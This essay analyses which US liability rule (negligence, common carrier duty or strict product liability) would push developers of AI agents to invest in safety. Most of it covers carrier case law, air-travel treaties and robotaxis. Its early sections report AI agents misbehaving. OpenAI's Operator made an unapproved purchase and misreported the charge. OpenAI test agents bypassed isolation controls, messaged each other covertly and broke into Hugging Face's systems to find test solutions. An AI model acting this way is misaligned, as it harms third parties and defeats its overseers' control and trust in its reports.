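# Common carrier duties, strict product liability and negligence: which liability rule makes developers of AI agents invest in safety

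## AI agents, safety spending and the rules of liability

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out actions, such as making purchases, changing code or driving, with little human involvement. The companies that build agents decide how much to spend on preventing harm, and liability law affects how much they gain from that spending because it determines who must compensate an injured person. American courts might apply three existing rules to these companies: ordinary negligence, the heightened duty that many courts impose on common carriers such as railways and buses, and strict liability for defective products. The rules differ in what an injured person must prove, and therefore in how often a company expects to pay compensation.

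### Agents and the people they can harm

A chatbot produces text on request, while *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that take an open-ended goal, plan how to reach it, and carry out the plan with outside tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. Consumers already use agents for shopping, personal finance and travel booking, according to *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Programmers do not write an agent's behaviour line by line. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a vending machine, which dispenses a drink whenever someone inserts a coin and presses a button, with an email filter that forms its own rules for recognising spam from examples. A company that trains an agent cannot list beforehand everything the agent will do, although it can test, restrict and monitor it.

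The developer is the company that trains or builds the agent. The deployer is the business that puts the agent into service for its own customers or operations, and the user is the person who gives the agent instructions. If a travel agency buys an agent from an AI company to handle bookings, the AI company is the developer, the agency is the deployer and the traveller is the user. A third party is someone the agent harms who neither uses nor deploys it, such as a hotel whose reservation system the agent floods with false bookings.

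The harm an AI agent does to a user can be small. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in its own web browser (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 without asking him. Delivery, a tip and other fees brought the charge to $31.43, which Operator misreported as $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to request confirmation before any purchase, and told Fowler that it had fallen short of its safeguards.

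A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and a research model not intended for release drove most of the activity. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, left messages for one another in a shared software service, and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed on their message board. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that about 700 agents carried out the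 attack.

OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, and it bore some of the harm itself. The agents' activity knocked out an internal software service on July 4, and later in the month agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. Hugging Face was a third party with no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the work the intrusion caused: closing the entry points, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials, bringing in outside forensic specialists and reporting to law enforcement. The staff also had to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code, so they ran an openly available model on their own machines.

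*Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia cited the break-in two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part. He used it to argue for mandatory secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, and said that Congress could not "leave this to the goodwill" of technology executives. The requirement that testing be secure is important because the break-in happened during a test.

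### What developers buy when they invest in safety

Developers test a model before release to learn what it can do and how it misbehaves, and they train it against harmful behaviour. OpenAI found that its earlier training had reinforced some forms of cheating, and it is now adding exercises that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Developers also limit an agent's permissions, for instance by cutting off its internet access or requiring a person to approve purchases, and they monitor the agent while it works. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Once trouble appears, developers can recall a system by withdrawing or disabling it, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the research model. They also pay for research with no immediate product, such as general methods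 for making models follow human intentions, and the results can help rivals as much as the company that paid.

OpenAI's account gives unusually direct evidence of what missing precautions might have achieved. The company had not applied all of its product protections to these tests. In a later experiment, the standing instructions and control software of the public ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI's researchers had improved the system using what they learned from the investigation.

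Figures on the cost of safety measures are scarce. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the increase. The company also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Delays like these may well cost more than the monitoring.

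Anthropic estimates that safety work used 6 percent of its AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers regularly report how they allocate computing power. The company adds that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together. The 6 percent is not comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, which is an overhead on monitored work rather than a share of research compute. Neither figure includes salaries.

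Outsiders have trouble estimating how much AI developers spend on safety. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to estimate safety's share of research from what the labs publish. A commenter objected that leading developers rarely publish work that makes their models more capable, so a real answer would need private data. None of these sources gives a yearly total in dollars.

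Safety research also uses computing power that a developer could otherwise sell to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety, with most of the shift early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent, or from 75 to 51 percent under a more pessimistic starting assumption. The percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but the trade-off also applies to ordinary accidents. Paying customers get less service, and much of the benefit goes to people who never paid the developer. In Gan's model, a regulator sets the limits on how the computing power is divided. Without one, a developer would weigh the lost revenue against the share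 of the harm it expects to pay for, which depends largely on tort law.

### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which a court can order compensation. In an ordinary claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed people in their position some level of care (duty), that the defendant's conduct fell below that level (breach), that the breach caused the harm (causation), and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate (damage).

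If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it could claim its repair and forensic costs as a real loss, although courts often restrict recovery for purely financial harm. To show breach, it could point to the protections that OpenAI did not apply, and to an internal team that noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, weeks before the break-in. OpenAI could answer that it had tested its isolation controls and that the agents combined software flaws nobody knew about. Hugging Face would also have to show that better precautions would have stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's own estimate about its monitors would help it do so.

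Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that a victim often cannot tell whether harm came from careless development or from an imperfection that a carefully built system would share. He suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice, in which courts multiply the patient's whole loss by the probability that the doctor's lapse caused it. If a victim lost $1 million and there was a 40 percent chance that proper monitoring would have prevented it, the developer would pay $400,000. Under the usual test, which requires causation to be more likely than not, the developer would pay nothing. The European Union considered, but did not adopt, a presumption of causation for victims who could show both fault and harm.

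The rules of liability differ mainly in how they treat breach of duty. Under negligence, a developer is liable only for harm that it causes by failing to take reasonable care, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing, however bad the injury. A common carrier has a heightened duty to give its passengers the highest practicable care, a standard that American courts developed for stagecoaches and railways in the nineteenth century. The carrier is liable for even slight negligence, but owes nothing if it met that standard.

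Strict product liability makes a seller liable for harm from a defective product, however careful the seller was. The injured person still has to prove the defect, and for some kinds of defect this is close to proving negligence. General strict liability is broader and makes a person or company liable for the harm it causes without proof of fault or a defect. Courts reserve it for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain dangerous even when done carefully.

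Hugging Face's legal position would depend heavily on the liability rule. Under negligence, the question would be whether a reasonable developer would have run those tests without its usual monitors. A common carrier's heightened duty protects passengers, and Hugging Face was in no sense OpenAI's passenger. Strict product liability applies to sellers, and OpenAI had not sold anyone the research model that did most of the damage. Under general strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove fault or show that the model was a product, but a court would first have to accept that testing such agents is abnormally dangerous, as blasting is.

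### Liability as a price on harm

A company that expects to pay for harm can treat liability like any other cost. Herbosch observes that a firm may skip a further safety investment if the claims it expects would cost less than the precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $50 million accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. It is worth buying because it prevents $2 million of expected harm, and a developer liable for the whole accident would buy it. If victims could prove their claims only a quarter of the time, the precaution would save the developer just $500,000, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. Economists have built formal models of care on this reasoning.

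The price would matter less if people could protect themselves in other ways, and users and deployers sometimes can. Because they contract with the developer, they can refuse to buy, pay less for a risky agent or negotiate who bears a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover security, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. Large deployers will protect themselves better this way than consumers who click through standard terms, and the law does not always protect those consumers. Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill on consumer agents, would require providers to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, but it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent buys something without authority, as Operator did with the eggs.

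Third parties cannot bargain at all. Herbosch compares a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in the treatment. Unlike the driver, the patient cannot weigh the risk and decline it, and neither can a pedestrian or a company whose servers an agent attacks.

Reputation leaves a similar gap because it influences developers mostly through their customers. A newspaper column about $31 eggs worries potential customers, and OpenAI responded to Fowler by promising stricter confirmation requirements. Harm to strangers gives customers less reason to leave. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI noted that the incident had not affected its own customers' data or product availability. A developer's reputation also suffers only when someone traces the harm to it. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16,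 its staff did not know whose model had attacked them. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it the next day. Liability has the same weakness because victims cannot sue a developer they cannot identify.

Developers sometimes spend heavily on safety after harming outsiders. OpenAI paused training and took on the cost of monitoring without a court order. It is hard to say how much of this came from concern for outsiders, because the agents had also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and an unreleased model, Astra, had just shown strong hacking ability in tests. To prevent harm, liability would have to affect decisions developers make beforehand, such as whether to extend their monitors to one more set of tests.

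Liability can also be too heavy. Some agents have externalised benefits, which go to people who don't pay the developer. For example, other road users avoid crashes as self-driving cars improve. Herbosch argues that developers have difficulty charging for such benefits early on, and that imposing liability too readily could delay or stop useful products. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may build too little, while one that pays for little of the harm may spend too little on safety. Ideally, developers would keep adding precautions as long as a further dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm, and would still build agents whose total benefits to society exceed their costs. Which rule brings developers closest to this: ordinary negligence, the common carrier's heightened duty or strict product liability?

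## What common carriers owe to passengers and shippers

Judges developed the heightened duty for common carriers. The Transportation Research Board's *Liability* (2019), a handbook for lawyers at American transit agencies, defines a common carrier as a business that carries people or things for hire and holds itself out as ready to serve anyone who asks. A city bus line fits this definition, but a haulier that works only for a few chosen clients does not.

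States differ on which businesses count as common carriers. Texas courts look for a business whose main purpose is transport. In *VIA Metropolitan Transit v. Curtis Meck*, Justice Boyd (2020) listed earlier rulings under that test, which found that a street railway and a wagon that hauled cotton were common carriers, while a school district's buses and a speedboat used for thrill rides were not. Illinois and California apply the term more broadly. Illinois Courts' *Common Carriers*, part of the state's standard jury instructions, includes Ferris wheels and elevators, though not escalators. In *Gomez v. Sup. Ct* (2005), the Supreme Court of California let the estate of a passenger who died after riding Disneyland's Indiana Jones attraction sue under the state's carrier statutes.

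Common carriers also have a duty to serve. Under the California code sections in Justia's *Article 1. Common Carriers In General* (2010), a carrier must, if it can, accept whatever it is accustomed to carrying, and may not favour one customer over another in time or price. People who argue about telecoms and online platforms usually mean this duty when they say "common carrier". The US Federal Communications Commission classified internet providers as common carriers in 2015 so that it could stop them from blocking or slowing particular traffic. It dropped the classification in 2017 and tried to restore it in 2024, but a federal appeals court blocked the attempt. That dispute was about access, not liability for injuries. The separate duty of safety is the one that bears on how much a developer would spend to prevent harm.

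### Goods

Shippers get stronger protection than passengers. English judges have held carriers of goods strictly liable since at least the early 1600s, partly because a carrier was a bailee, someone who holds another person's property for them. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company v. Hudgins Produce Company* (1915), the Arkansas Supreme Court called a carrier "practically an insurer" of the goods it accepts and presumed that the last of several lines to carry freight was at fault unless proven otherwise. A carrier escapes liability only if the loss came from one of five causes: an act of God such as a flood, the public enemy (in practice a hostile army), the shipper's own fault, public authority such as a customs seizure, or the nature of the goods themselves. Because theft is not one of these causes, a carrier must pay for stolen freight however well it guarded the load.

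A carrier can be liable for damaged goods even if it was not negligent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri Pacific Railroad Co. v. Elmore & Stahl* (1964), a fruit shipper had sent 640 crates of honeydews by rail from Rio Grande City, Texas, to Chicago, where they arrived spoiled. The jury found that the melons were sound when the railway took them, and that the railway and its connecting lines had done all their work without negligence. The railway would have won an ordinary negligence case on those findings. But it had to pay because the jury would not find that the melons had spoiled solely because of their natural tendency to do so.

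A shipper has to prove that the goods were in good condition when the carrier received them, that they arrived damaged, and how much the damage cost. To avoid liability, the carrier must then prove both that it was not negligent and that one of the five causes did the damage. If nobody can work out what happened, the carrier pays. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that while goods are in transit, only the carrier can learn what damaged them. The railway argued that a fruit shipper knows more about fruit, but the majority thought a carrier could find out what condition the melons were in when it accepted them.

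People harmed by AI agents face the same imbalance, because the developer usually holds the logs and test results.

Railways charged for the risk they bore. The majority observed that freight rates already reflected the rule, and Justice Douglas noted in dissent that a shipper could get full carrier's liability by paying a 10 percent higher rate. This shipper had chosen the lower rate, which Douglas read as limiting the railway's liability for spoilage to negligence. The majority disagreed, partly because in 1906 Congress had barred carriers from limiting their liability for damage to interstate freight.

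### Passengers

Courts did not make carriers insurers of passengers, as they did for goods. In *Nunez v. Professional Transit Management of Tucson, Inc.* (2012), the Arizona Supreme Court traced this distinction to English courts of the 1790s, which reasoned that passengers, unlike parcels, have some ability to protect themselves. Carriers instead owed passengers a heightened duty of care, which the U.S. Supreme Court recognised in 1839.

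Section 2100 of California's Civil Code still requires a carrier that transports people for payment to "use the utmost care and diligence for their safe carriage" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2025). In *Webster v. Ebright*, Judge Sparks (1992) held that the section covers only common carriers, not everyone who charges for a ride. Illinois judges tell jurors that a carrier is "not a guarantor of its passengers' safety" but must use "the highest degree of care consistent with the mode of conveyance used" and with the practical operation of its business.

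The reference to practical operation limits the duty. A bus company could prevent many falls by refusing to move until every rider had sat down, but a city service could hardly run that way. A passenger who falls has to identify something the company should, and practicably could, have done differently. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 902. Duty of Common Carrier* (2025) collects authorities that hold carriers liable for slight negligence but not as insurers of their passengers' safety. Georgia's statute requires "extraordinary diligence" and excuses a carrier that has used it. Texas requires a little less, the conduct of a "very cautious, competent, and prudent person", and its courts have said that this does not mean the utmost or greatest care.

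In a few states, a passenger can recover without proving that the carrier was at fault. Louisiana courts have required the carrier to prove that it was not even slightly negligent once a fare-paying passenger shows an injury. California's section 2101, in Justia's *Article 2. Carriage For Reward* (2007), requires carriers to provide vehicles that are safe and fit for their purpose, and no degree of care excuses a failure. A California carrier's liability for a defective vehicle is therefore close to a manufacturer's under strict product liability. Illinois carriers are liable when an on-duty employee deliberately harms a passenger, even if the attack had nothing to do with the job. That rule dates to an 1882 case in which a brakeman assaulted a passenger who had accused him of having the passenger's lost watch.

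These protections cover only passengers, and only while they are travelling. In Illinois, the relationship starts when a person is boarding, which can include standing in line for a train, and lasts until they have had a reasonable chance to reach a place of safety after getting off. California courts do not apply the heightened duty to minor, commonplace hazards in a station. A carrier owes only ordinary care to a pedestrian in the path of its streetcar. In *Whiteru v. WMATA* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals held that a passenger who falls into a non-public area, even by accident, generally becomes a trespasser and loses a passenger's protection. A carrier that knows, or has reason to know, that such a person is there and hurt must still give reasonable help.

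Judges gave two main reasons for asking more of carriers than of other businesses. Early steam railways had primitive safety features and injured many people. Passengers also depended completely on the carrier, because they could not inspect the track or take over the brakes. In 1842 a Massachusetts court gave a justification that a modern economist would recognise: "throwing the risk upon those who can best guard against it".

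### The collapsed seat in *Bethel*

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, found neither reason good enough. On June 19, 1989, a passenger named Bethel boarded an M5 bus in midtown Manhattan and sat opposite the rear door, on a seat that could be folded up against the wall to make room for a wheelchair. He said it collapsed at once and the fall severely injured his back. When an inspector later tried to straighten the seat, a hinge broke and the seat collapsed again.

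Bethel could not show that the Transit Authority knew about the defect. He relied on a repair record with two entries for work on a "Lift Wheelchair" 11 days before the accident, and argued that a proper inspection at that time would have found the defect. The Authority's liability therefore depended on how thorough its mechanics should have been. The trial judge told the jury that the Authority owed "the highest degree of care that human prudence and foresight can suggest" in maintaining its vehicles, and asked the jury whether, considering that duty, a reasonable inspection would have found the defect. The jury found for Bethel on this ground alone.

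Judge Levine (1998), in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority*, threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial, with no dissent. He wrote that technology and heavy regulation had made public transport at least as safe as private travel, so the first reason for the rule no longer held. His main argument, which would have applied even if buses were still dangerous, was that reasonable care already rises with danger. Negligence law requires the care a reasonable person would take given how likely harm is, how bad it could be and how far the victim depends on the defendant. The court had applied this idea to a power company that ran high-voltage lines through a residential neighbourhood, holding that ordinary due care was enough to require precautions that matched the risk. Levine saw no reason why buses should need a separate rule.

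The Arizona judges followed him in *Nunez* and dealt more directly with dependence. They reasoned that a patient under anaesthetic depends on the surgeon at least as much as a rider depends on a bus driver, yet under the common law the surgeon owes only the care that a reasonable surgeon would take.

New York's version of the rule had also produced odd results. It covered only the roadbed, vehicles and dangerous equipment, so carriers owed just ordinary care to a passenger who was thrown to the floor by a careless driver or tripped on a broken platform. Before instructing the jury, trial judges had to decide whether a folding seat was an appliance that could cause great danger and loss of life.

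Levine reasoned that reasonable care already takes account of danger and dependence, which implies that the old instruction added nothing, yet he ordered a new trial because the wording might have affected the verdict. The most likely explanation is that the words influence jurors even if they add little in theory. Levine took this concern from a 1928 law review article, which criticized the instruction for inviting jurors to search a carrier's conduct for faults. He cited no evidence on how often that changes a verdict. He agreed with the lower court that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider Bethel's case under ordinary negligence.

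New York's judges have since removed what was left of the special treatment. In *Boyd v Manhattan & Bronx Surface Tr. Operating Auth*, Judge Smith (2007) held that a bus passenger injured when a metal hand strap slid out of position had to prove that the operator knew of the defect, or would have known with reasonable care. He also told trial judges to drop a sentence from the standard jury instruction that seemed to suggest a carrier's duty was special.

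### Where the heightened duty survives

Most states that have considered the question still apply the heightened duty. Boyd collected decisions in 2020 applying it in Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island. Illinois, Oregon and Texas also apply it. Indiana's supreme court rejected the rule in 1919, followed by Michigan in 1963, New York in 1998 and Arizona in 2012. The District of Columbia's highest court said in 1994 that it had never imposed a higher duty. The agency that runs the Washington Metro therefore owes riders on the same trains reasonable care in the District and the highest degree of care in Maryland.

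Texas came close to replacing its stricter standard for common carriers with ordinary negligence in *Meck*. A San Antonio bus driven by a trainee stopped abruptly at just under five miles an hour, and a standing passenger fell against the partition behind the driver. He needed surgery for a herniated disc in his neck, and the jury put his damages at $121,000. Five of the nine justices left the 165-year-old rule in place without defending it, because ordinary negligence would have led to the same verdict. The transit agency's own witnesses had agreed that drivers should avoid hard stops and check the back door before pulling away.

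In *VIA Metropolitan Transit v. Curtis Meck*, Chief Justice Hecht wrote for the other four justices, who agreed with the result but wanted to abandon the rule. He noted that American transit riders made 10.1 billion trips in 2017 with 241 deaths, about one for every 42 million trips. Boyd answered that nothing in the trial record showed that the risks had gone away, and that VIA's riders often stand, without seat belts, in a moving vehicle. Both can be right, since Hecht's figures cover only deaths and the passenger in this case had a neck injury.

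Hecht also objected that the rule treats similar people differently. Texas school buses are not common carriers, so the rule entitles a paying adult on a city bus to more care than a child on a school bus. He repeated the Arizona judges' warning that the heightened duty comes close to making the carrier an insurer, because the carrier could have avoided almost any accident by acting differently in some way. Illinois tries to prevent this by telling jurors that the carrier is not a guarantor. It is hard to know whether jurors absorb that instruction as fully as the one about the highest degree of care.

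One argument for keeping the rule is that it settles the level of care before trial, because the judge tells jurors that carriers must always take great care. Under *Bethel*, each jury decides how much weight to give danger and dependence, and one jury may give them less than another. This matters most to a business planning its precautions in advance, although how much a higher standard changes its spending is a question for the economics of care. Injury and damage claims took a modest but uneven share of transit agencies' fare revenue, averaging 4.65 percent and ranging from 1.45 to 12.14 percent in a 1994 survey reported by the Transportation Research Board. These figures do not separate agencies under the heightened duty from the rest.

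The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes Restatements of the common law that courts often follow. Section 40 of its Third Restatement lists common carriers and their passengers among the "special relationships" that create additional duties, but requires only reasonable care. A business generally need not rescue a stranger from a danger it had no part in creating, but a carrier must take reasonable steps to protect a passenger from other passengers, outsiders and the passenger's own conduct. A comment to section 3 treats the courts' language about a "high degree of care" as ordinary negligence applied to a very large risk. Section 7 lets courts modify the ordinary duty in exceptional cases.

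### Airlines and the Montreal Convention

For international flights, governments replaced this patchwork with the Montreal Convention of 1999, which combines strict liability with a presumption of fault and has 140 member states. A passenger must show that an accident caused death or bodily injury on board the aircraft or during boarding or exit (treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 2004). Up to a fixed amount per passenger, the airline then pays the proven loss however careful it was. Above that amount it also pays, unless it proves that its own negligence or other wrongful act did not cause the damage, or that a third party was solely to blame.

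The treaty sets the threshold in special drawing rights, a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund defines. The threshold started at 100,000 and has been 151,880 since December 28, 2024, or about $202,500 at the exchange rate in ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reviews the figure for inflation every five years. The threshold does not cap compensation, although people often call it a limit. The model ticket notice from the airlines' trade association, IATA (2024), states that there are no financial limits for death or bodily injury.

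If an overhead locker bursts open in flight and causes a passenger a $1 million loss, the airline pays the full amount unless it can prove that it maintained the locker properly and was not otherwise negligent, in which case it pays about $202,500. The passenger's own negligence can reduce either payment. Airlines may offer more generous terms in their contracts but not less generous ones, and courts may not award punitive damages.

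An airline is liable for lost or damaged cargo without proof of fault, unless the cause was a defect in the goods, bad packing by someone else, war or an act of public authority. Unlike a railway, it has no general defence for an act of God. Compensation is capped at 26 special drawing rights per kilogram, about $35, unless the sender declares a higher value and pays any extra charge.

For a badly injured passenger, the most valuable part of the scheme may be the burden of proof. Above the threshold, an airline is still liable only if it was at fault, but it has to prove that it was not, as the railway had to in the melon case. This helps the passenger because the airline holds the maintenance records and crew reports.

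## Whether an agent's developer can be treated as a common carrier

Railways, bus companies and airlines owe common carrier duties because they carry people or goods for a living. Most AI developers do neither, so a court would need a reason to extend carrier law to them. The case is strongest for self-driving cars, because the agent moves passengers, and two law students at Seattle University have based an argument on that fact.

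### The argument about carmakers

In 2013 Dylan LeValley, then a third-year law student, urged courts to hold makers of self-driving cars to the same heightened duty as carriers of passengers. Alejandro Monarrez, also as a student, took up the proposal in the same law review in *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2020). Both relied on two questions that courts ask when deciding whether a business is a carrier, namely whether the operator controls how the passenger travels and whether the passenger is in the operator's care.

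Monarrez reasoned that a passenger in a fully automated car chooses when and where to go, while the maker's software controls how the car gets there, changing lanes, braking and avoiding collisions without human input. Owning the car makes little difference, because an owner can rotate the tyres and replace the wipers but cannot maintain proprietary software, which makers such as Tesla update remotely.

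On care, he argued that makers encourage people to hand over the driving. People then read or fall asleep, and if they grab the wheel in an emergency they may make things worse because they have not been watching the road. They depend on the maker much as rail passengers depend on the railway.

Monarrez conceded that makers "do not fit the characteristics of common carriers generally", because they design and build vehicles rather than run a transport business. He therefore asked courts to create a new liability scheme that borrows from carrier law. No court appears to have done so.

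The concession weakens Monarrez's argument more than he allowed. Control and care help courts classify businesses that already transport people, but they do not turn other businesses into carriers. Patients depend completely on pacemakers that work without their input, yet a pacemaker's maker is still a manufacturer. Some of the crashes Monarrez cited also involved Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that required drivers to keep watching the road, so those drivers had not placed themselves wholly in the maker's care.

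His best-known example does not fit the rule, because the victim was a pedestrian rather than a passenger. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. As Monarrez describes it, LeValley's version of the rule would have makers owe the highest duty to the public, which is more than a railway owes to people outside its trains.

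### Robotaxi operators

A company that runs its own driverless taxis is much closer to the legal definition of a common carrier. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), reports more than 450,000 driverless trips a week for paying members of the public in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. The commission authorises Waymo to operate as a charter-party carrier, a business that carries passengers for hire. The filing included an updated safety plan for a larger service area, and CPUC (2026) approved it with effect from August 14.

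The permit lets Waymo collect fares but does not determine what it owes an injured rider. That depends on whether Waymo is a common carrier under the Civil Code. Its offer of rides to the paying public suggests that it is.

Recent rulings against Uber strengthen the argument. Uber has long maintained that it only connects riders with independent drivers. On July 31, 2025, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court rejected that position and ruled that Uber is a common carrier that owes its riders the utmost care, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Will Face Trial in California Rider Sexual Assault Cases* (2025). The case combined more than 500 lawsuits by passengers who said drivers had sexually assaulted them.

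Federal judge Charles Breyer reached the same conclusion under North Carolina law on April 10, 2026. He wrote that Uber "clearly qualifies as a common carrier" and owes riders a "non-delegable duty" (quoted in Top Class Actions, 2026). A company with such a duty remains liable when an independent contractor causes the harm. Breyer relied on Uber's advertising and on its control over fares, matching, payments and safety measures. Waymo also takes bookings and fares, and it has no driver it could call an independent contractor.

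Carrier status still depends on the state. According to Blume Forte's *Uber Sexual Assault Liability* (2026), Breyer noted that Florida and Texas have exempted ride-hailing companies from carrier obligations by statute and that North Carolina could have done the same. Whether such an exemption would protect a robotaxi company may depend on how the state classifies the company. Smith and Wansley report in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) that California has written rules specifically for robotaxis, while Arizona applies its existing ride-hailing rules to them.

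The Uber trials also give some idea of how much carrier status helps an injured person. Brianna Mensing, the passenger in the North Carolina case, said that her driver had grabbed her leg. Before trial she dropped her negligence and product defect claims and her request for punitive damages, leaving only the carrier claim for the jury (Bloomberg Law's *Uber Assault Plaintiff Drops Negligence Claim in Second Trial*, 2026). She won $5,000 without having to prove that Uber itself had been careless.

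Other passengers have done better without the carrier rule. In February 2026 an Arizona jury awarded $8.5 million to a passenger after finding that the driver was Uber's "apparent agent", according to Law360's *Uber’s Latest Bellwether Loss Could Portend Trouble For Co* (2026). In September an arbitrator held Uber vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong, for the death of a 23-year-old woman who was struck by a car after her driver pulled over beside a California highway. Her parents received $40 million, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026). Carrier status does not guarantee that a passenger will win, since Uber was cleared in its first California trial, which followed Schulman's ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber Unfazed by Sexual Assault Trial Verdicts* (2026).

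In these cases, passengers needed a way to hold Uber liable for its drivers' conduct. Robotaxi passengers don't need that, so carrier status would help them mainly by raising the standard from reasonable care to the utmost care.

Courts may get few chances to decide the question. Cowan (2026) explains in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for injury lawyers, that Waymo's account holders agree to arbitrate injury claims. Arbitrators' decisions do not bind later courts. Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars can sue in court if they have no Waymo account, but they are not passengers and so could not claim a carrier's heightened duty. The people who could claim it are therefore the least likely to produce a precedent on it. Cowan advises lawyers to plead negligence and product defects and does not mention a carrier claim. Steven M. Sweat, an injury lawyer, tells prospective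 clients only that California law "may" treat companies that carry paying passengers as common carriers.

A smaller dispute could fall under the stricter rule for goods, which has traditionally made a carrier liable for losing a passenger's luggage once it has taken charge of it, even without negligence. Gazetteer SF reports that Daniel Linley, a San Francisco tennis instructor, sued Waymo in small claims court. He alleges that the car's trunk would not open at the end of his ride, and that the car drove away with $1,000 of equipment while he was on the phone with the company. If a court applied the rule, the main question would be whether Waymo had taken charge of a bag in a trunk that only its system could open.

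### Agents that carry nothing

A shopping or coding agent does not transport anyone, so its developer does not meet any definition of a common carrier discussed so far. A court could treat the developer as one only by analogy, and the analogy is much stronger in some respects than in others.

Many developers offer agents to the public, and anyone who pays the listed price can usually subscribe, much as anyone with a fare can board a bus. A developer that builds an agent under contract for a single bank is more like a haulier with a few chosen clients. Developers also suspend accounts they consider dangerous. Carriers may turn away dangerous passengers, but a developer with a carrier's duty to serve would have to justify its refusals and might become slower to cut off a suspicious user.

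Control is harder to judge. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) describe a user who delegates a goal and an agent that chooses what to do, much as in Monarrez's car. They also point out that some agents pause for approval before each action while others complete whole tasks unsupervised, and that the developer, the deployer or the user may choose the setting. Bus passengers, by contrast, cannot choose to approve each turn. A rule based on control might therefore cover an agent in one mode but not in another.

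Users also depend on developers, since users cannot inspect a model any more than a passenger can inspect the track. They can partly protect themselves with spending limits and narrower permissions, though many will not know which permissions are risky. The New York judges in *Bethel* thought ordinary negligence already took account of this kind of dependence.

The analogy to common carriers is most plausible for entrusted property, because agents often need a customer's passwords, card details or files. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe agents that buy things with stored payment details. However, a carrier of goods holds a physical object that it must hand over at the end of the journey, while a developer holds a copy of a card number and the customer still has the card.

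Suppose a customer stores card details with a shopping agent and asks it to buy a camera. The agent enters the details on a fake shop's website, and thieves spend $3,000 with them. Under ordinary negligence, the customer would have to show that a reasonable developer would have screened the shop. Under the heightened duty, it could be enough to show that the developer left out a practicable safeguard, such as asking the customer to confirm any unfamiliar seller. Under the rule for goods, the customer would need to show only that the details were safe when the agent received them and that thieves then got them through the fake shop. Theft is not one of the five excuses, so the developer would pay even if it had been careful.

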